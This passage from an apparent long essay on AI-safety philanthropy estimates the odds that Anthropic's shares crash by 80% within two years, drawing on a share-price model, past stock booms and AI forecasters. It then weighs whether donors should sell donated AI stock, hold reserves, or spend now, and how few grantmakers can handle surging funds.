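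Amazon is an extreme case of valuation falling while revenue grows. Its shares fell by more than 90% between December 1999 and September 2001, while its annual sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. A collapse in Anthropic's revenue is harder to imagine than a collapse in its valuation. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so an 80% fall from that year's figure would still leave 2.4 times the revenue of 2024. For revenue to collapse, most customers would have to leave or a government would have to shut the company down. Valuation is the better measure for grantmakers because the new donors are giving shares.

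Whether Anthropic has crashed also depends on the starting value. In mid-October, when Chen took his numbers, its latest confirmed valuation was $965 billion, from a funding round in May, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a guide from the broker Capital.com. A crash from that value means a fall to $193 billion, and a crash from the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion means a fall to $300 billion. The first trade briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, and a crash from that value means a fall to about $400 billion. If Anthropic were worth $350 billion in 2028, it would have crashed from its first-trade value but not from the other two.

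Chen also leaves open whether one lab has to fall or all of them, and whether the price has to be down 80% at the end of the two years or only at some point before then. The timing would have changed the answer for Cisco, which makes network equipment. Its shares closed at about $80 in March 2000 and were below $12 in September 2001, a fall of more than 85%. By March 2002 they had recovered to about $17, just short of an 80% loss. The September price would have mattered to a charity that had to sell donated shares that month, and the March price to a donor who could wait.

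### What a simple share-price model gives

The standard baseline model in finance treats each day's percentage change in a share price as a random draw. Over a long period, these changes compound so that the price follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The main input is the volatility, σ, which measures how widely the price typically swings in a year. The version used here also assumes that the future price will, on average, equal today's price.

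The chance that the price stands at or below a fraction *k* of today's level after *T* years is then:

Φ((ln *k* + σ²*T*/2) / (σ√*T*))

Φ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below the number in the brackets. For an 80% fall over two years, *k* is 0.2 and *T* is 2. With a volatility of 65%, the number in the brackets is (−1.609 + 0.423) / 0.919, or −1.29, which gives a probability of 9.8%.

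Some prices fall that far and then recover. To get the chance of touching the 80% line at any time, the model adds a second term for those cases:

(1/*k*) × Φ((ln *k* − σ²*T*/2) / (σ√*T*))

At 65% volatility this comes to 5 × 1.35%, or about 6.8%, which brings the total to 16.6%.

| Yearly volatility | Chance of standing 80% lower after two years | Chance of touching that level at any time |
|---|---|---|
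| 50% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 65% | 9.8% | 16.6% |
| 80% | 19.6% | 31.3% |

So Claude's 10% is the model's result for any share with 65% volatility, and doesn't reflect a view about AI. The commenter who would have guessed higher may expect larger price swings, or may be thinking of the price at its lowest point.

Anthropic's own trading gives a first idea of its volatility. The shares first closed at $97.17, then at $88.30, and on 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). On Friday 4 December they rose 10.98% to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), so they must have closed at about $82.79 the day before.

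Those five closing prices give four changes over ten trading days. Squaring the logarithm of each change, adding the squares and scaling the sum to a 252-day trading year gives a volatility of about 81%. At that volatility, the model gives a roughly 20% chance of a crash, twice Claude's figure.

That estimate is very rough, because four price changes are compatible with a true volatility anywhere from about 50% to well over 100%, and the first weeks after a listing are usually more turbulent than the following years. Prices of long-dated options on the shares would be a better guide, since they reflect how much movement traders expect. For a newly listed company that is still losing money, 65% over two years seems a fair middle guess. Large, established technology companies usually have volatility well below that.

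In the next table, the volatility stays at 65% and only the question changes. The table assumes that OpenAI is as volatile as Anthropic and that the correlation between them is 0.8, the illustrative figure used earlier for funders' fortunes.

| What counts as a crash | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is 80% below its mid-October valuation after two years | 3% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are both 80% below their current value after two years | 5.5% |
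| Anthropic is 80% below its 4 December price after two years | 10% |
| At least one of the two is 80% below its current value after two years | 14% |
| Anthropic touches 80% below its 4 December price at any time | 17% |

The figure in the top row is so low because Anthropic's value has risen by about 70% since the May funding round. It would now have to fall by 88% to reach $193 billion.

### What the model leaves out

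The model assumes no expected gain, which makes it somewhat pessimistic, since investors usually expect to be paid for holding risky shares. If Anthropic's expected gain were 10% a year, the 10% chance of a crash would drop to about 7%. Assuming no expected gain also means that, at 65% volatility, the median outcome after two years is a loss of about a third, and a small number of very large gains bring the average back to zero.

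Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes constant volatility, but real markets have calm and violent periods, and large falls are more common than a bell curve predicts. It also ignores debt. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further and forces other borrowers to sell. The Bank of England found in July that leverage in equity markets had "increased significantly", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

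An investor can expect AI to advance quickly and still lose a lot of money on AI shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a well-known AI investor and former OpenAI researcher, runs a fund called Situational Awareness, named after his essay predicting very rapid AI progress. In July, CNBC reported that the fund had to sell its public stock holdings after heavy losses, according to *nightsky81's Shortform* (2026).

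### How often earlier booms ended this way

Past stock booms provide a check on the model. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, identifies 40 cases since 1926 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

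A 40% fall after a boom is about as likely as not. The share-price model roughly matches that historical record, giving an asset with a volatility of about 45% a 53% chance of being down 40% at some point within two years. The same asset has only about a 2.5% chance of being down 80% at some point in that period, and a 1.4% chance of being down at least that much at the end. An 80% crash across the whole AI sector therefore looks quite unlikely, though extending the record this way relies on the model's estimates of extreme falls, where it is weakest.

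Even the dot-com bust, the most famous technology crash, would have missed Chen's threshold, because the fall was too small and took longer than two years. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Two years after its peak, it was down by a little over 60%.

Some individual companies did worse than the index. Amazon and Cisco each lost more than 80% of their value within two years of their peaks, though Microsoft, which was already very profitable, lost about 65% in 2000 and then partly recovered. The index understates the risk for Anthropic and OpenAI because they are individual companies without Microsoft's record of profits.

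But these falls are all measured from a peak, which people could identify only afterwards. Chen's question covers two years, and the Nasdaq more than doubled in the two years after March 1998 and fell by about a quarter in the two years after March 1999. Many people were already calling technology shares a bubble at both starting dates. They were right in the end, but a forecast of an 80% crash within two years would have been wrong both times.

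### The evidence of 2026

Investors have become more nervous about AI this autumn. Butcher (2026) reported in *Pathfounders Newsletter* that the big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in late October as Wall Street questioned the cost of building data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for about $500 billion of that. It was Alphabet's worst day ever. Some of the year's largest private funding rounds took place in the same week, so not all technology investors shared these doubts.

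The Nasdaq Composite was down 2.3% on the day Anthropic listed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). US stocks sank to their lowest level since April. Spivak (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Went Fine But Stocks Crashed Anyway. What Gives?*, sees this as part of a pattern that began in early October, in which investors repeatedly get past a worrying event and then resume selling. Investors had hoped the listing would revive AI shares, but Almazora (2026) calls Anthropic the "latest casualty" in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*.

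None of this comes close to an 80% fall. Anthropic's shares briefly traded near $115 on their first day and had touched $75.61 by the following Tuesday, a drop of 34%. Losing 80% would take almost four drops of that size with no recovery in between. By 4 December the shares were back above the price Anthropic had sold them at. The autumn's trading is good evidence that AI shares are volatile, which the model already includes. It is much weaker evidence about which way they will go next, because today's price already reflects news that every investor has read.

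Anthropic's 12-fold revenue growth in a year is the best argument against a crash, since very few companies in the dot-com boom grew at a similar rate. But Tangermann also reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. The roughly $117 billion that it expects to keep from its offering and private sale would cover losses at that rate for 2.8 years, slightly longer than the two years in Chen's question. This estimate is rough because an accounting loss can include non-cash costs, such as share awards, and because Anthropic's spending is growing.

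Anthropic has also made about $800 billion of data-centre commitments, according to Butcher. That is nearly seven times what it expects to keep from the share sales, so most of the money will have to come from future revenue or from more borrowing and share sales. A company with costs fixed so far ahead can get into trouble if its revenue grows more slowly than it planned.

Politics could also slow the labs' growth. Tangermann notes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress, and that a scandal at Nvidia may bring closer scrutiny of chip exports. But tighter limits on new data centres might also protect companies that already have plenty of computing capacity.

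The Bank of England warned in July that vulnerabilities in the prices of risky assets had persisted, and in some cases grown, since the previous December. In late November it added that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI companies delivering the profits that investors expect, according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Between the two warnings, Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion.

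A central bank has good reason to warn about a disaster that has a one-in-twenty chance of happening, so its warnings are better evidence of how bad a crash would be than of how likely it is. They also strengthen the case that a fall, once it started, could feed on itself. But Anthropic is growing unusually fast and has plenty of fresh cash. These considerations roughly cancel out, which leaves about a 10% chance that Anthropic's price in two years will be 80% below its early December level, though anything from 5% to 15% is reasonable. For Anthropic and OpenAI together, about 5% is a better guess.

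### Can AI forecasters do better?

The claim that AIs are superhuman forecasters is only slightly too strong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing two contests, ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models and people predict events. It keeps adding questions about future events, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others ask how a data series such as a share price or an economic statistic will change. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025,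 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model. AI models have since closed that gap.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete to forecast the same few dozen news events over a season. A system from the startup Mantic came eighth in summer 2025. A little over a year later, Alexander counted the Cup among the contests in which AI matches or beats the best humans.

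These results belong mostly to specialised systems from forecasting startups. Alexander puts general models such as Claude and ChatGPT about six months behind, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. So Claude's 10% in October probably came from a weaker forecaster than the ones the other commenter had in mind. Claude was also estimating the odds that its own maker will crash, which is a reason to ask a few other models.

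### Why a rare event two years away is harder

A good average score doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 20%. When the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04, where lower is better. When it does, they score 0.81 and 0.64, so the worse forecaster looks better. The better forecaster leads by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The lead would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 144 independent questions.

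Nobody has 144 independent questions about technology crashes to test forecasters on. The shares of hundreds of companies fell together between 2000 and 2002, so those companies are closer to one test than to hundreds. AI forecasters have also earned their reputation mainly on questions resolved within weeks or months, and a two-year forecast made today can't be graded until December 2028.

Share prices are also hard for any forecaster to predict, because traders with a lot of money at stake have already used the public information. A very good AI forecaster would probably start with option prices and a model like the one above, then make a small adjustment, so it could add little to what the market already implies.

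AI is a known weak spot for forecasters. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. This summer they gave a 5% chance that before the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carried a $1 million prize. AI has since solved one. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Some experts disagree that forecasters have this problem.

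If forecasters do underestimate AI progress, they may also overestimate p(crash), since better models should bring in more revenue. This is a fairly weak reason to lower the estimate, because rapid progress could also help cheaper competitors catch up or frighten a government into taking control of a lab. Shareholders could lose heavily in either case.

To plan for a crash, grantmakers need answers to conditional questions such as "If Anthropic crashes, will Chinese AI development stall?" These are harder for AI forecasters than traditional questions such as "Will Anthropic crash?" About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to think AIs are still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but expect gradual improvement. The institute should have a better measure of AI performance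 on them in a few months.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose AI research stalls, and investors sell their shares because of it. It would be correct to forecast that progress will probably be slow if the labs crash, although the crash did not cause the slowdown. To find out what the crash itself would change, a grantmaker needs forecasts that hold the state of research fixed. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for a human panel but easy for an AI. No study has yet shown how well this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

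Chen's commenter has a good idea for p(crash), but it needs a more precise question. One option is to ask whether Anthropic's shares, adjusted for any splits, will close at or below $18.38 on 4 December 2028, which is 80% below their price on 4 December 2026. Another is to ask whether they will trade at or below that price at any time by then. Asking several AI forecasters both questions would cost very little and would help check their reasoning. The second probability can't be lower than the first, and in the share-price model it is 1.6 to 1.8 times as high. A forecaster who gives nearly the same answer to both probably hasn't considered that the shares could fall that far and then recover.

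## Would money for AI safety be worth more or less after a crash?

A crash would leave AI safety with less money, but that would do less harm if each dollar had also become less useful. One of Chen's commenters suggests that "maybe it's fine, because funding is worth much less in that world". This comes right after the remark about Anthropic employees who expect an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy, so "that world" is probably one in which AI itself has slowed down and AI shares have fallen.

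The argument is that a crash would slow AI progress, which would make the risks less urgent, so a dollar spent on reducing them would do less good. How strong this argument is depends mostly on what caused the crash.

### Would a crash mean slower progress?

The argument works best if the crash follows a technical stall, in which new models stop getting much better and investors who had paid for rapid growth sell their shares. One commenter thinks a crash "probably implies way less imminent RSI". That is right in this case, because AI systems that have stopped improving can't do much to speed up the research behind their successors. The commenter also asks whether Chinese AI would stall, and Chen answers "Yeah probably". That is a good guess here, since Chinese developers use broadly the same methods and would run into the same limits.

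In a credit squeeze, lenders stop paying for data centres and the labs have to cut their plans. The methods still work, but the labs have less computing power to run them. Progress would probably slow for a few years and then pick up. Existing chips would keep running, under new owners if necessary. A Chinese company with Chinese lenders might barely be affected by a squeeze in the United States, so China could catch up.

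Cheap competitors could ruin the leading labs' shareholders without slowing AI much. If customers can get nearly the same service for a tenth of the price, those labs lose the profits that were meant to pay for their next models, but capable AI spreads faster. Some of the competitors could be Chinese, in which case a crash would be a sign of Chinese success.

Chen's counterexample is "govt shuts down Anthropic in favor of X bot". Anthropic's shareholders would lose nearly everything, while its customers, and perhaps its staff and chips, would move to the rival. Recursive self-improvement could be as close as before, but at a company that might care less about safety.

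This November, share prices fell while AI made technical progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that the market had dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. He also reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. The fall was far smaller than 80%, so the episode is weak evidence of what a real crash would do to research budgets, but it is a good reason not to treat share prices as a measure of what AI can do.

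### Would slower progress make a dollar less useful?

Slower progress would postpone the risk, and some grants would lose most of their value, such as one for an emergency team to test a dangerous model that is no longer coming out next spring. Training researchers, developing theory and passing laws all take years, so grants for that work are more likely to succeed if dangerous systems arrive in 2035 than if they arrive in 2028. A crash would also make computing power cheaper, and researchers would cost less to hire because labs would lay some off.

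The commenter also leaves out how scarce money would become. When funding is plentiful, grantmakers have already paid for the best projects, so extra money goes to mediocre ones. After a crash, good projects would lose their funding, and a new donation could save one of them.

A question on the EA Forum, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, takes the opposite view from Chen's commenter. It argues that donations are needed most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, goes badly, and that AI shares would probably fall sharply in that case. Effective altruist donors would then be rich if AI goes smoothly but poor when "we urgently need more money".

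This seems only half right. An AI company can make enormous profits while its systems are becoming dangerous, and its shares may fall only after something has gone badly wrong. Money for prevention is most useful before that point, when donors who own AI shares would still be rich. Chen also mentions the counterpoint that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI has turned out less powerful than expected, and responds with the technical evidence. That evidence is good, and the autumn's mathematical proofs have strengthened it. It makes a stall in AI progress less likely, but it doesn't give us reason to expect shares to fall in the scenarios where AI is dangerous.

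### A dollar of stock against a dollar of cash

A simple example shows what a donor would need to believe to justify selling. Suppose an AI share has a 10% chance of falling 80%. If it is fairly priced, a dollar of it must still be worth a dollar on average, so it has to grow to about $1.09 in the other 90% of cases. (0.9 × $1.089 plus 0.1 × $0.20 is $1.) Let *v* be how much good a dollar does after a crash, compared with a dollar when there has been no crash. The value to the cause is then:

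- a dollar of stock: 0.98 + 0.02*v*
- a dollar of cash: 0.9 + 0.1*v*

Stock and cash are worth the same when *v* is 1. If a crash halves the usefulness of a dollar, stock is worth 0.99 and cash 0.95, so the donor should keep the shares. If a crash doubles it, stock is worth 1.02 and cash 1.10, so the donor should sell.

The gap between cash and stock is 0.08 × (*v* − 1), where 0.08 is the chance of a crash multiplied by the size of the fall. At a 5% chance of a crash, the gap would be half as big, but the donor should still sell if *v* is above 1 and hold if it is below. Grantmakers who disagree about p(crash) can therefore agree about whether to sell, even though they disagree about how much it matters.

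This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that AI shares are fairly priced. If they are expected to beat cash by 12 percentage points over the two years, cash is the better choice only if *v* is above 2.5. A donor who sells can keep much of that extra return by buying a broad share index, although the index would probably fall somewhat in an AI crash too.

### Mission hedging

As investment advice, the commenter's argument is a case of mission hedging. The economist Roth Tran introduced the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015) by considering how a foundation should invest in a company whose business it opposes. Roth Tran showed that the foundation may do better by buying more of the company's shares than by following the usual advice, which was to sell them on principle or to ignore the conflict and invest for profit.

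In her model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both their value and the amount of some harmful activity. The foundation then spends everything it has on reducing the harm. For each dollar of endowment, shifting a little money from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the foundation's expected success in proportion to:

Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E[*U*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ]

Here *U* is the good that one more dollar would do, and *r*ⱼ and *r*ₖ are the two assets' returns. The right-hand term reflects the ordinary preference for a higher return. The covariance on the left is positive when asset *j* tends to pay more in situations where money is more useful. In the example, stock and cash have equal expected returns, so only the covariance remains. It comes to 0.08 × (1 − *v*) in favour of stock, as before.

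AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) uses the standard example of an anti-smoking foundation that owns shares in a tobacco company. If the company gets advertising laws weakened, its shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight back with. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money.

This works only if an extra dollar does more good when the harm is greater. Roth Tran gives the example of a campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. If that fraction is 1%, the campaign helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in one with 20 million. AI safety research might work similarly if a technique removes a fixed fraction of the risk and AI stocks rise along with the risk.

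But under her model, some foundations should do the opposite. A foundation that trains unemployed people needs money most in a recession, so it should own fewer of the shares that fall with the market. AI safety resembles both cases. It has more danger to deal with in a boom, like the anti-smoking foundation, and more good projects without funding in a crash, like the job-training one.

Selling AI shares is unlikely to slow AI companies much, so that is a weak reason to sell or keep them. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors would have to account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before avoiding it made the firm clean up. *When to diversify?*, an EA Forum post published after FTX failed, cites an estimate that a dollar invested in the average listed US company makes the company about three cents bigger, with a smaller effect for the largest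 companies.

That post also breaks the benefit of mission hedging into quantities that are easier to estimate. The benefit, as a yearly return, is the investment's volatility times the volatility of the donor's impact per dollar times the correlation between them. With a share volatility of 65%, an impact volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the benefit is about 2% a year. The 0.3 is the post's own figure for AI stocks, and by its estimate a donor who cares only about AI risk could plausibly keep 20% of their portfolio in them. The post cautions against taking its numbers literally.

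Its main recommendation, by contrast, is that most donors should own assets that other effective altruists don't, and could even bet against what the others hold. When effective altruists as a group have a lot of money in one risky asset, another donor who buys it will be rich when the others are too, which is when extra money does the least good.

*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tested the idea for AI under a range of assumptions. Adding a hedge usually looked worse than putting the same money into a well-diversified portfolio. One reader replied that more AI exposure might still make sense, since the hedge is "only valuable in worlds where it takes off". Taken literally, that claim sets *v* to zero, which would make stock worth 0.98 and cash 0.90.

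These estimates are for a donor who has a diversified portfolio and is considering adding AI shares, but Anthropic's founders and many of its employees start with nearly everything in one AI company. Even the 20% allocation that *When to diversify?* considers plausible would require them to sell most of their holdings.

### How much should the field sell?

It is easier to estimate *v* as the product of two factors, usefulness (*u*) and scarcity (*s*). Usefulness is how much good the same grant would do after a crash compared with no crash, if total funding were unchanged. Scarcity is how much more good the next dollar would do because less money is available.

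Suppose every doubling of the field's funding adds the same amount of good, so the next dollar does twice as much good when total funding halves. Suppose also that 75% of the field's money is in AI shares, which is about the middle estimate for a couple of years from now. A field with $100 million would have $107 million without a crash and $40 million after one, so scarcity would make a dollar 2.7 times as useful after a crash. The commenter would be right only if the same grant did less than about 37% as much good as before. If extra funding loses its value more slowly, so halving the total makes the next dollar only 41% more useful, the threshold is about 61%.

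The table's usefulness figures are rough guesses for each cause of a crash. In the credit squeeze, the field's other assets also fall by 30%. In the government shutdown, only Anthropic's shares fall, and they make up two thirds of the field's AI holdings.

| Cause of the crash | Usefulness (*u*) | Scarcity (*s*) | Worth of a dollar (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical stall | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Credit squeeze | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
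| Cheap competitors | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Government shuts down Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

So the commenter is right about a technical stall but probably wrong about the other three causes. If those three are equally likely, a stall would have to account for about 70% of the chance of a crash to bring the average *v* down to 1. That seems too high, given that AI is proving famous theorems and the labs have huge bills to pay. At a more plausible 40%, *v* is about 1.5, and moving a dollar from AI stock into cash does about four cents' worth of extra good.

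Four cents is a modest gain, and it shrinks as more donors sell, because money would then be less scarce after a crash. With the same assumptions, the best share of the whole field's money to keep in AI stock is:

(1 − *u*) / (0.8 + 0.089*u*)

If the average usefulness of money after a crash is 0.6, as the guesses in the table imply when a stall is 40% likely, the best allocation to AI shares is about 47%. A field with 75% in AI shares should then sell a bit more than a third of them. This result depends heavily on the average usefulness, which nobody has measured. The best allocation falls to 23% if usefulness is 0.8 and rises to 72% if it is 0.4.

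The formula applies to the field as a whole, but an individual donor usually controls only a tiny part of it. Many of the biggest holders can't sell yet or may not want to, so a donor who can sell now has a good case for selling more than a third.

Donors willing to change causes have another reason to sell. If AI safety grants became nearly useless after a crash, these donors could buy malaria nets instead, so their dollars would keep more of their value. If the Anthropic employees are right that the whole economy would fall too, poor households would probably need those dollars even more.

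### Ways to prepare

One of Chen's commenters calls "Preparing for an AI crash" an interesting topic. Donors and the groups they fund can prepare for a crash in several ways, and the most direct is to sell early.

For the hypothetical engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022, the gift and the company's match are worth $7.35 million at the 4 December price. After an 80% fall, her donor-advised fund would have $1.47 million left to give if it had kept all the shares, or $4.41 million if it had sold half of them beforehand. She should donate the shares and let the fund sell them, because she would then get the match and a charity generally pays no capital gains tax when it sells.

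According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, a guide for donors, some Anthropic staff could sell part of their shares in April, but so many kept them that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. The guide says keeping them "paid off handsomely" when the May funding round raised Anthropic's valuation. However, one good result doesn't make holding the shares a good bet for charity. The guide advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants, which fits a cause where a dollar is worth more after a crash.

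A reserve protects the group that holds it. A research group that spends $3 million a year and gets half of it from Anthropic employees would lose $1.2 million a year if those donors cut their giving by 80%. With $1.2 million in the bank, it could keep all its staff for a year while it looked for other donors or shrank gradually. To build that reserve, it has to hire fewer people now. It also has to keep the reserve in cash or something similarly safe, since Anthropic shares would lose value just when the group needed the money.

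A multi-year grant paid up front has a similar effect, but the funder takes on the risk. Suppose a donor promises a group $1 million a year for three years and sets aside $3 million in AI shares to pay for it. If the shares fall 80% after the first payment, the remaining $2 million becomes $400,000, and the group gets $1.4 million in total. If the donor pays everything at the start, the group gets the full $3 million. But paying up front makes it harder to stop a project that is going badly. A good compromise is to sell enough shares on the day of the promise to cover the whole grant, keep the cash in a separate account, and release it as the group reaches its milestones. The FTX Future Fund's grantees would have been far better off if it had done this.

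Reserves and up-front grants mostly affect which groups have money after a crash. If every donor still held their AI shares, the groups with cash would survive and the rest would compete for what was left. The field as a whole would have more to spend after a crash only if someone had sold shares beforehand.

Faster spending also protects money from a crash, since a donor can't lose what a charity has already spent. But money spent now can't rescue good groups afterwards, so the case for spending faster depends mainly on what the money would achieve now.

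### Spend now or wait?

The best argument for spending now is that time may be short. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continue, and added, "We also might not." If we do, a grant for a two-year research programme starting in 2028 will come too late. The *New York Times* article that Matrice Jacobine quotes describes Moskovitz as also concerned that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control.

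Another reason for existing funders to hurry is that money for AI safety is scarcer now than it will probably be later. If new donors add $1.6 billion a year, total funding will be about 2.6 times today's level, and an extra dollar will do only about 38% as much good as it does now. A crash would leave money about as scarce as it is now, so an existing funder who waits would gain little from scarcity even then. If no crash comes, their money will do much less good than if they had spent it now. Waiting makes sense only if later opportunities are much better.

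Money for AI safety could be worth more later. If AI systems become good enough to do most safety research themselves, a funder could get far more research per dollar by paying for computing power than by paying salaries today. Funders will also know more about which dangers are real and which methods work. They can't recover money they spend now on a bad idea, and there are too few grantmakers to check every proposal carefully if spending grows very fast.

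Coefficient or Tallinn could sensibly spend faster now on things that take years to build, such as new organisations and experienced researchers, and save some cash for computing power later. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, will be giving after most of their shares unlock next spring, when money is already becoming plentiful, and many will be new to choosing grants. But they can donate shares to a donor-advised fund, have it sell most of them at once, and take a year or two to decide who gets the cash.

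## Can so few grantmakers spend the money well?

When the Anthropic engineer's shares unlock next spring, someone will have to decide which research group gets the money. Few people do that job. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made this estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to perhaps 70 to 90.

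80,000 Hours warns that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money "might take years to deploy". It wrote its guide to grantmaking careers after several funders said they were worried about finding enough staff. Its best guess is that donors had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. If the high forecast for new donations is right, grantmakers will have about that much to give away every year.

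### Dollars per grantmaker

The field now gives away about $1 billion a year. That would rise to $2.6 billion under the middle forecast and $5 billion under the high one. The last column of the table assumes there are 45 grantmakers today, the midpoint of Hazell's range, and that the amount each one handles stays the same.

| Yearly giving | Each of 60 grantmakers handles | Each of 30 grantmakers handles | Grantmakers needed at today's load |
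|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $17 million | $33 million | 45 |
| $2.6 billion | $43 million | $87 million | 117 |
| $5 billion | $83 million | $167 million | 225 |

Each grantmaker could handle more money than they do today, though. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $100 million each, 50 people could give away $5 billion.

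So few grantmakers could spend the money well only by making big grants. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 25 proposals properly in a year and funds all of them. At that average, they would give out less than $1 million. To give out $100 million, they would have to make grants averaging $4 million.

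So a shortage of grantmakers is more likely to push funders towards large grants to groups they already know than to leave billions of dollars unspent forever. Those grants take the least staff time per dollar. Fewer small, unusual proposals would get funded, and some past ones have turned out very well. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS was then a side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and it now takes around 100 people at a time.

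According to grantmakers, some of this damage is already happening. While at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Catherine Brewer, who works there, told 80,000 Hours that two researchers leaving a major lab started a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and she thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had responded more slowly.

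### Are good projects the real shortage?

A rival explanation is that the field has too few good projects and people to run them, in which case more grantmakers would just compete to fund the same groups. An essay in *The Counterfactual*, cross-posted to the EA Forum in May 2026, argued that expanding today's fellowships and research organisations would not be enough to solve AI safety. Hazell himself suspects that starting and growing very ambitious organisations is even more neglected than grantmaking.

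The best evidence against this explanation comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Mendel (2025) reported in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team had roughly tripled its staff in a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with three people investigating them. The team thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the extra money should have gone to worse ones.

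That observation is useful, but the people who judged the impact had also chosen the grants, and Mendel was writing to recruit colleagues. It also covers growth only to $140 million, which is far less than billions.

At that scale the rival explanation looks much stronger. If employing one person at a nonprofit costs, say, $250,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 4,000 people and $2.6 billion for 10,400. The middle forecast would therefore require about 70 more grantmakers and 6,400 more people for them to fund. Finding the 6,400 looks harder than finding the 70, even though grants for computing power would reduce the number of people needed, perhaps by a lot.

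In practice the two shortages overlap, because a grantmaker can help create projects. But someone who would make an excellent grantmaker might well make an excellent founder, so filling one role can take people from the other. Hazell calls the choice between the two "kind of a close call" for a senior person.

### Why funders don't simply hire more people

Funders can't fill their grantmaking jobs, which is odd because plenty of people would like to give away other people's money. When Coefficient offered Mendel a grantmaking job, it told him he was the only candidate still under consideration. A year later, the team wanted three or four more technical grantmakers and doubted it would get enough good applicants.

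Coefficient wants grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather do research. Mendel says the team will lower its hiring standards slightly but fears that lowering them a lot would do long-term damage, and he concedes this may be the wrong trade-off. Good applications are going unread, so it's fair to ask whether hiring a merely decent grantmaker would be worse than leaving the job unfilled.

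One alternative is to hire experienced grantmakers from other fields and teach them about AI. They already know how to assess a budget, check references and manage a set of grants. Some people in the field reply that these skills are quick to learn, while good judgment about AI safety takes much longer. That reply is more convincing for grantmakers who will design new projects than for those who will check whether an established research group can manage its money. On large grants, Mendel already judges the research while a generalist colleague checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board.

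### The case for scoring grants

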